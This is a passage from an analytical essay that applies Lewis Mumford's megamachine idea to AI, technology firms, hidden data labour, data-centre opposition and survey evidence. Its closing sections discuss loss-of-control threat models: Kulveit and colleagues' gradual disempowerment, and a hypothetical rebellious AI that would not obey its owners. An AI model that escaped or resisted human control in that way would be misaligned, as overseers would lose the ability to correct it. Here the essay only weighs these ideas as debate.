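In *Apocalyptic AI*, Sacasas repeats that AI is a last effort to prop up the modern world, with its faith in scale, efficiency and control. He turns to the historian David Noble for the religious side of this faith. Noble argued that Western technology grew out of Christian hopes of salvation and never lost them. Mumford had also written about a religion of the machine, but Sacasas doesn't mention him.

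*Your AI Is Not a Tool* draws on Illich and the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. Sacasas argues that a person can pick up a tool and put it down, whereas AI is an environment that changes how people perceive and judge, however carefully they use it. He quotes a reader at a company with 600,000 people, who says the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. This would be a third reason for complying, besides the bribe and the blackmail, because people whose judgement has changed may not notice what they have given up. It would also make Mumford's advice to weigh the drawbacks rather useless. But Sacasas admits that his evidence is anecdotal. The theory is also difficult to check, since a user who feels no different could be unaffected or could have failed to notice the change.

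### Weizenbaum and inevitability

Sacasas comes closest to Mumford's myth when he writes about inevitability. In 2012 he coined the term "Borg Complex", after the *Star Trek* aliens who absorb everyone they meet, for the habit of declaring that resistance to technology is futile. In *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (2025), he suggests that such talk, made worse by the kind of rivalry Latouche describes, may be the main reason AI is spreading. He finds it curious that people who think AI is inevitable work so hard to impose it. Ohio State University has made its students use AI, Purdue has made "AI competency" a graduation requirement, and software companies keep adding AI functions that nobody asked for.

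This is less curious than Sacasas thinks, since a university may teach AI because it sincerely believes that employers will expect its graduates to use it. But he is right that every such requirement helps the prediction come true.

Sacasas quotes Joseph Weizenbaum rather than Mumford. Weizenbaum created the early chatbot ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s and later became a critic of his own field. He called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who believe in it no longer feel responsible for what they do. The resemblance to Mumford is probably no accident, since the two men corresponded. Loeb has studied their letters. In the preface to *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), the book that Sacasas quotes, Weizenbaum repeats Mumford's remark that it sometimes matters that a scientist says what humanists have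 been shouting for ages.

Weizenbaum's call for courage suits Loeb's account better than Mumford's hope for a change of belief. Someone who already dislikes a system, but stays because they would lose too much by leaving, needs courage more than a new belief. Weizenbaum asked this especially of teachers of computer science, and he meant the ordinary courage to risk one's career or annoy powerful people.

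### Use and approval of AI

Loeb's account implies that people will go on using a technology after they have stopped liking it. AI use has grown while opinion of it has soured. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34 per cent of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. In another survey that year, half of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. This is weak support for Loeb, because the people who worry about AI may not be the people who use it.

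Programmers are a better test, since most of them use AI. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 per cent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 per cent a year earlier. The share with a favourable view of the tools fell from over 70 per cent to 60. In *Programming Isn't Special*, the programmer Glyph writes of AI, "It's making us all miserable, but we are using it".

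Even so, 60 per cent is a majority, and the bribe is enough to explain why these programmers go along. Some of the fall may come from late adopters who were never keen. People can also complain about something and still find it worth having. Graeff (2026), in *The AI Bargain*, expects that AI will be "just good enough that we won't give it up", which requires no blackmail. To tell these explanations apart, a survey would have to follow the same people over several years and ask what they would lose by stopping.

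Most people would lose less by giving up a chatbot than by giving up Facebook, because they would not lose touch with friends. But they might fall behind colleagues who use chatbots, or their employers might not let them stop using them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer did double, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. The order seems to have worked, but the result does not show whether the developers liked the tools or would have chosen them. People who wanted to keep their jobs followed a manager's instruction, which is not quite the bribery or blackmail that Mumford and Loeb had in mind. Mumford thought that rewards had replaced only part of the old coercion, and a good deal of the rest survives in workplaces.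 Where employers and universities require AI, high use is poor evidence for any theory about why people want it.

### What would count against Loeb

It is hard to think of anything people could do that would count as evidence against Loeb's account. In his terms, people who like Facebook have taken the bribe, and people who dislike it but stay have given in to blackmail. Those who switch to a rival are still choosing from what the megamachine offers. If people give up social media altogether, this may only show that they can do without it. Reformers help to produce a "kinder, gentler bribe", and activists who organise on Twitter draw everyone further into the system.

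The best reply is to separate Loeb's claims about particular services from his claims about the megamachine. Whether people stay on Facebook because they would lose too much by leaving is a factual question, and sometimes the answer is no. Pew found that 71 per cent of American teenagers used Facebook in 2014–15 and only 32 per cent in 2022. Teenagers evidently found that they could do without it, which counts against Loeb's claim that no new network could challenge it. He could fairly point out that many of them use Instagram, which the same company owns, but they also took up TikTok, which it doesn't own.

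A new law could provide another test. Since 2003 Americans have been able to keep their mobile number when they change phone companies. A similar law could let people leave a social network and still exchange messages with the friends who stayed. If hardly anyone left, most users were probably there because they liked it.

The claim that every choice within the system strengthens it can't be tested in this way, and Loeb would do better to drop it. Mumford did not need it. He wrote that where the bribe worked smoothly, the two unforgivable sins would be "continence and selectivity". On that view, someone who keeps the refrigerator and gets rid of the television is already resisting a little. Loeb quotes the line but then treats such a person as still inside the machine. Mumford's standard is more useful for AI because it focuses on whether people can use AI for some things and refuse it for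 others without a heavy penalty. Someone who uses a chatbot at home generally can. A student at Purdue has to show competence in AI to get a degree, and the developers in the study by He and colleagues were ordered to use it.

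## Large AI systems and technology firms described as a megamachine

Loeb regarded Google and Facebook as megatechnics, parts of a wider megamachine. Other writers have applied Mumford's ideas to artificial intelligence as a whole, but they disagree about whether it consists of a vast hidden workforce or a machine that hardly needs people.

### Crawford's mines and warehouses

The best-known version comes from Kate Crawford, an Australian scholar who studies the social effects of AI. In *Atlas of AI* (2021), she calls AI "another kind of megamachine" because it depends on factories, supply chains and human labour around the world that companies keep out of sight. She compares it to the Manhattan Project, in which 130,000 people worked in secret under military direction to build the atomic bomb, thousands of them without knowing what their work was for.

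Crawford visited some of the places she thinks AI depends on. In Utah she looked down at a National Security Agency data centre. The agency had at first refused to tell journalists whether the centre used 1.7 million gallons of water a day. At an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey, robots carried the shelves while people picked out the oddly shaped objects that robots could not handle. The workers could be off-task for only fifteen minutes in a ten-hour shift, and many wore knee braces or wrist guards. Crawford is more interested in how far companies already treat such people as robots than in whether robots will replace them.

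Her opening example, a lithium mine in Nevada, is weaker because it mostly concerns electric cars. By her own figures, one Tesla Model S battery takes as much lithium as more than 7,000 smartphones, and Tesla alone used half the world's lithium hydroxide.

Crawford also stretches Mumford's definition. In her summary, he developed the concept to show that every system, however immense, consists of the work of many individual people. By that definition, any supermarket chain would be a megamachine. Mumford also required central command, which General Leslie Groves provided in the Manhattan Project. Nobody has such authority over Nevada miners, Taiwanese chip makers and Kenyan content moderators, who work for separate companies that deal with one another by contract. AI as Crawford describes it is closer to Latouche's world market than to anything in Mumford. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2023)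 finds her comparison plausible. It helps in looking for labour that companies would rather not mention, but is less useful for finding out who is in charge.

### Kingsnorth's Machine and McGlynn's myth

In *Against the Machine*, the English novelist Paul Kingsnorth (2025) writes that people will be "not even cogs in the Machine", since it can increasingly run without them. He then quotes Mumford's warning that rulers' mistakes could once be corrected, because nine-tenths of humanity lived beyond the rulers' reach, but no longer can be.

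In *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?*, a 2025 interview with Sayers, Kingsnorth credits Mumford with the idea of a machine made of human parts. He describes the parts as slaves, a picture Mumford had largely given up by 1966. In a passage quoted in *The Cassandra of ‘The Machine’* (The New Atlantis, 2026), Kingsnorth's own Machine is "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance" rather than an organisation. It is more like a creature in his 2023 essay *Rage Against the Machine*, where he describes networked computers as a body that is coming to life and asks whether its mind might come from a supernatural realm. He told Sayers that he stood by the description of the body but did not know what the mind was.

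Charles Carman, who reviewed the book for The New Atlantis, reasonably objects that such claims are too vague to call correct or incorrect. If a drive for control is the sign of the Machine, he asks, who isn't part of it? Kingsnorth is more definite about what to do. He advises drawing personal lines and keeping to them. He has no smartphone and says he will never use an AI.

Conor McGlynn, a doctoral candidate in public policy at Harvard, stays closer to Mumford in *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (Compact, 2026). He uses "megamachine" only for the pyramid age and applies Mumford's myth of the machine to AI. His example is a speech in which Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, compared advanced AI to a "promised land" that humanity might die trying to reach. McGlynn argues that enthusiasts and pessimists share a faith in this promised land and disagree only about the odds of reaching it.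 In his account, the faith is shielded from criticism because believers credit the technology with every benefit and blame people for the harms. If students stop thinking for themselves, for instance, believers say the schools have failed to adapt.

That describes much of the talk about AI in schools and offices. It is less fair to the pessimists, whom McGlynn faults for wanting to "realize the benefits while mitigating the risks". That aim need not be religious, since doctors have it too when they prescribe drugs with side effects.

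### Does the machine still need human parts?

Crawford describes a machine that depends on workers whom companies conceal, whereas Mumford expected workers to be removed from the modern machine because they might disobey. They can't both be right about the same jobs, and some evidence bears on the question.

Chatbots learn partly from people who rate their answers, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of such raters in the tens of thousands. Other workers screen out harmful material so that users don't see it. Delton, in *What Now, Humanist?*, cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) on Kenyans who earned two dollars an hour moderating violent and pornographic material. These workers are easy to replace. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform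 owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya, and people who had lived on its tasks lost their income.

So far this supports Crawford, but some of the hidden workers have been automating their own jobs. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers used a language model to do it. AI companies now also use models to rate other models, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answer without a rater. People still do some of the work of training, but more of it now goes to specialists. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to train AI, said in 2025 that it paid them over $85 an hour on average.

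The strongest evidence for Mumford comes from Anthropic, an AI company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in October 2025 that AI, chiefly the company's own model Claude, was already writing about 90 per cent of the code on many of its teams. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. This shows that a machine can take over most of a highly skilled task, but not that Anthropic needs 90 per cent fewer engineers. The figure also does not cover the people who build the data centres or moderate content.

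Mumford and Crawford are therefore each right about some of the work. Mumford's main concern, though, was whether the remaining people could stop the machine by refusing to work, and AI workers differ greatly in their power to do so. When the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The Kenyan labellers had no such power. They resemble the farmers whom pharaoh's officials drafted by the thousand, while the researchers resemble the priests. If Claude takes over more of the research as well, the researchers' threats to leave will become less effective.

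### Command, secrets and power

AI has no single commander. Delton mentions that Altman once proposed a public "Manhattan Project for AI", whose results would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Instead, a race emerged between OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and between American and Chinese companies. Mumford thought the Cold War had produced two megamachines, so rivalry does not rule them out, but AI as a whole cannot be described as a single megamachine unless rivalry itself counts as a form of command.

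In his 1964 essay, Mumford wrote that even in dictatorships the centre of authority "now lies in the system itself", and that the elite who run the system are trapped in it too. Kingsnorth makes the same point when he tells Sayers that there is no central computer to hit with a pickaxe. But if the centre can be everywhere, no evidence of divided control can count against the claim. In 1970 Mumford returned to a single ruler, with an American president in the king's role, and that claim could at least be checked.

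A single company fits the idea of a megamachine better than the industry does, because it has a chief executive, a hierarchy and specialised staff. But it can't conscript anybody, and it depends on firms it doesn't control. Anthropic, for example, rents computers from Amazon and from Google, which is also a competitor. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, and it buys its most important machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A government that controls one of these bottlenecks has real power over the industry, as the United States has shown since 2022 by restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

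Companies also give some of the power away, which pharaoh never did with his workforce. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a strong model with open weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could download, change and run it without asking permission. Open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones, though, and training them takes a large cluster of chips.

Large AI systems also differ from Mumford's megamachine in their funding, which has so far come mostly from investors and customers rather than the state. Mumford wrote that after the war the bomb project spread from airfields and rocket sites to universities and a hundred other fields, tying once independent enterprises to a central organisation. The atomic energy programme spent $35 billion in twenty years. In 2025 the Pentagon offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, while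 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent well over $300 billion between them, mostly on data centres and chips. War may still come to drive AI, as Mumford thought it drove the megamachine.

Secrecy is a better match. OpenAI initially promised openness, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, training data and hardware. Mumford's Egyptian priests, however, understood the calendar they kept from everyone else, whereas Graeff points out that deep-learning models are opaque in themselves. Their builders can publish every number in a model and still be unable to explain why it rejected a loan application.

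Surveillance is the closest match between Mumford's megamachine and today's AI systems. Mumford feared a system that would monitor every conversation, and people now tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and quarrels. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order ended that autumn. The episode shows how much of its users' conversation the company held, and also that the company was subject to a court's authority.

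Mumford estimated that the pyramid builders produced at most 10,000 horsepower. Companies are now building data centres that draw a gigawatt, roughly 130 times as much. Even so, the International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and expected that share to grow quickly. Aluminium smelting is also a large industry, so electricity demand alone does not explain why AI has been called the Antichrist.

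### Computers that invent

Mumford saw the computer as a closed system. It could work through a program faster than any person but could not invent a new one, because everything in it came from the people who wrote the program and supplied the data. A living mind, in contrast, was open to new experience and could change its own purposes. He could therefore fear the people who controlled computers while regarding the computers themselves as rather limited.

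Results from July 2025 refute the premise. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new, so the models could not repeat proofs that people had given them.

Every proof by a human mathematician is implicit in the axioms, just as the computer's proofs were. A defender of Mumford who argued that the computer therefore only unpacked what people had given it would have to say the same of human mathematicians.

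Another result counts against Mumford's claim that a computer could not supply the idea behind a program, which is its algorithm. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs, a computer scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than in the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969.

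Mumford's warnings still hold up quite well, because they never depended on the premise. A ruler who wants a file on every citizen needs only a computer that follows orders. But Mumford loses the reassurance that the machine would always need people for new ideas. He could still say that none of this shows that a computer can judge what is worth doing, and people did choose all of these problems.

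Crawford's argument also still holds, because AlphaEvolve works only on problems for which people have supplied a way to score the answers, and its language models learned from text and code written by many other people.

### Opposition to data centres

People have resisted data centres, sometimes successfully, despite what Mumford called the myth of the machine, the belief that nobody can resist it. Time reported in February 2026 that nearly 200 people, both Republicans and Democrats, had met in a church in Richmond, Virginia, to fight AI development in the region with the world's largest concentration of data centres. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre project after residents objected to the amount of water and power it would use.

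In November 2025 two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that regulates Georgia's electricity prices. They won by wide margins after campaigning against rising bills and the cost of powering data centres. Customers also resented paying for a nuclear plant that had gone far over budget. By the November 2026 elections, candidates of both parties were campaigning against utility bills they blamed on data centres.

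These cases refute the claim that resistance is useless, but they don't show that local opposition can stop AI, because a company that loses one site can look for another. The Tucson developer continued to pursue its project outside the city, with a new design that needed much less water for cooling. Kingsnorth has not entirely ruled out bombing data centres, but he too argues that someone would build more. This is the rivalry Latouche describes, and it is a better reason for pessimism than anything supernatural.

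Kingsnorth is inconsistent about whether the Machine is inevitable. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Witness to the Great Unsettling*, he wants to reject that claim, as Mumford did. Yet in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he watches the Machine grow and writes that "none of us can stop it", a belief Mumford would have called the myth of the machine.

### Markets, bureaucracies and people nobody needs

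Farrell and colleagues make a less gloomy comparison, arguing that large models belong with writing, markets and bureaucracies as technologies that let people use what others know. A price compresses information about supply and demand into one number, so buyers don't need to understand how producers make the goods. A language model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the workers who rated the model's answers.

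Farrell and colleagues' account can include Crawford's hidden workers without assuming that a commander directs the system. It also leaves open whether the results are good. Market prices don't reflect the harm from pollution unless a government taxes it, and before 2008 central banks watched a few key figures while problems grew in housing. Societies responded to earlier technologies with libel law, deposit insurance and financial regulators, all of which people had to fight for. Farrell and colleagues worry that centralised ownership will let AI companies keep most of the gains, but they treat this as a familiar kind of political problem.

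They were wrong about how far the technology would go. In March 2025 they wrote that large models were fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making the models bigger would not change this. Models that find new algorithms and carry out long software projects are hard to describe as better library catalogues. The comparison with bureaucracies can still hold, since a bureaucracy with clever officials is still a bureaucracy. But AI may be able to work without people, which markets and bureaucracies have never done.

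*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states and economies have served people reasonably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the paper argues, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want, and each step may look sensible at the time. It compares this to the position of states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. The paper draws on economics and political science and doesn't use Mumford's vocabulary. McGlynn also uses the phrase "gradual disempowerment", but for the spread of machine values such as speed and efficiency.

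The argument nevertheless extends Mumford's. He worried that people would find the bribe too good to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to worry that it will stop, since the bribe serves no purpose if the system no longer needs people's compliance.

Pensioners are a good reason to doubt this argument. Most of them do no paid work and few could fight, yet governments in rich democracies treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that votes count for less when a government can do without the whole population. That answer is hard to test because nobody has yet seen a state in that position.

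None of this requires a single AI with goals of its own. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, traces the fear of such an AI to the 1990s and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and considers it a scandal that this fear still shapes debate. That scorn is harder to justify now that models can work on long tasks by themselves, but the fear of a rebellious AI is separate from the concern about a megamachine. Kingsnorth comes closest to that fear when he describes a body that is acquiring a mind. People who fear a rebellious AI want to make sure that it obeys, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every AI did what its owner asked. Mumford counted on people being able to refuse an order, so he saw perfect obedience itself as the danger.
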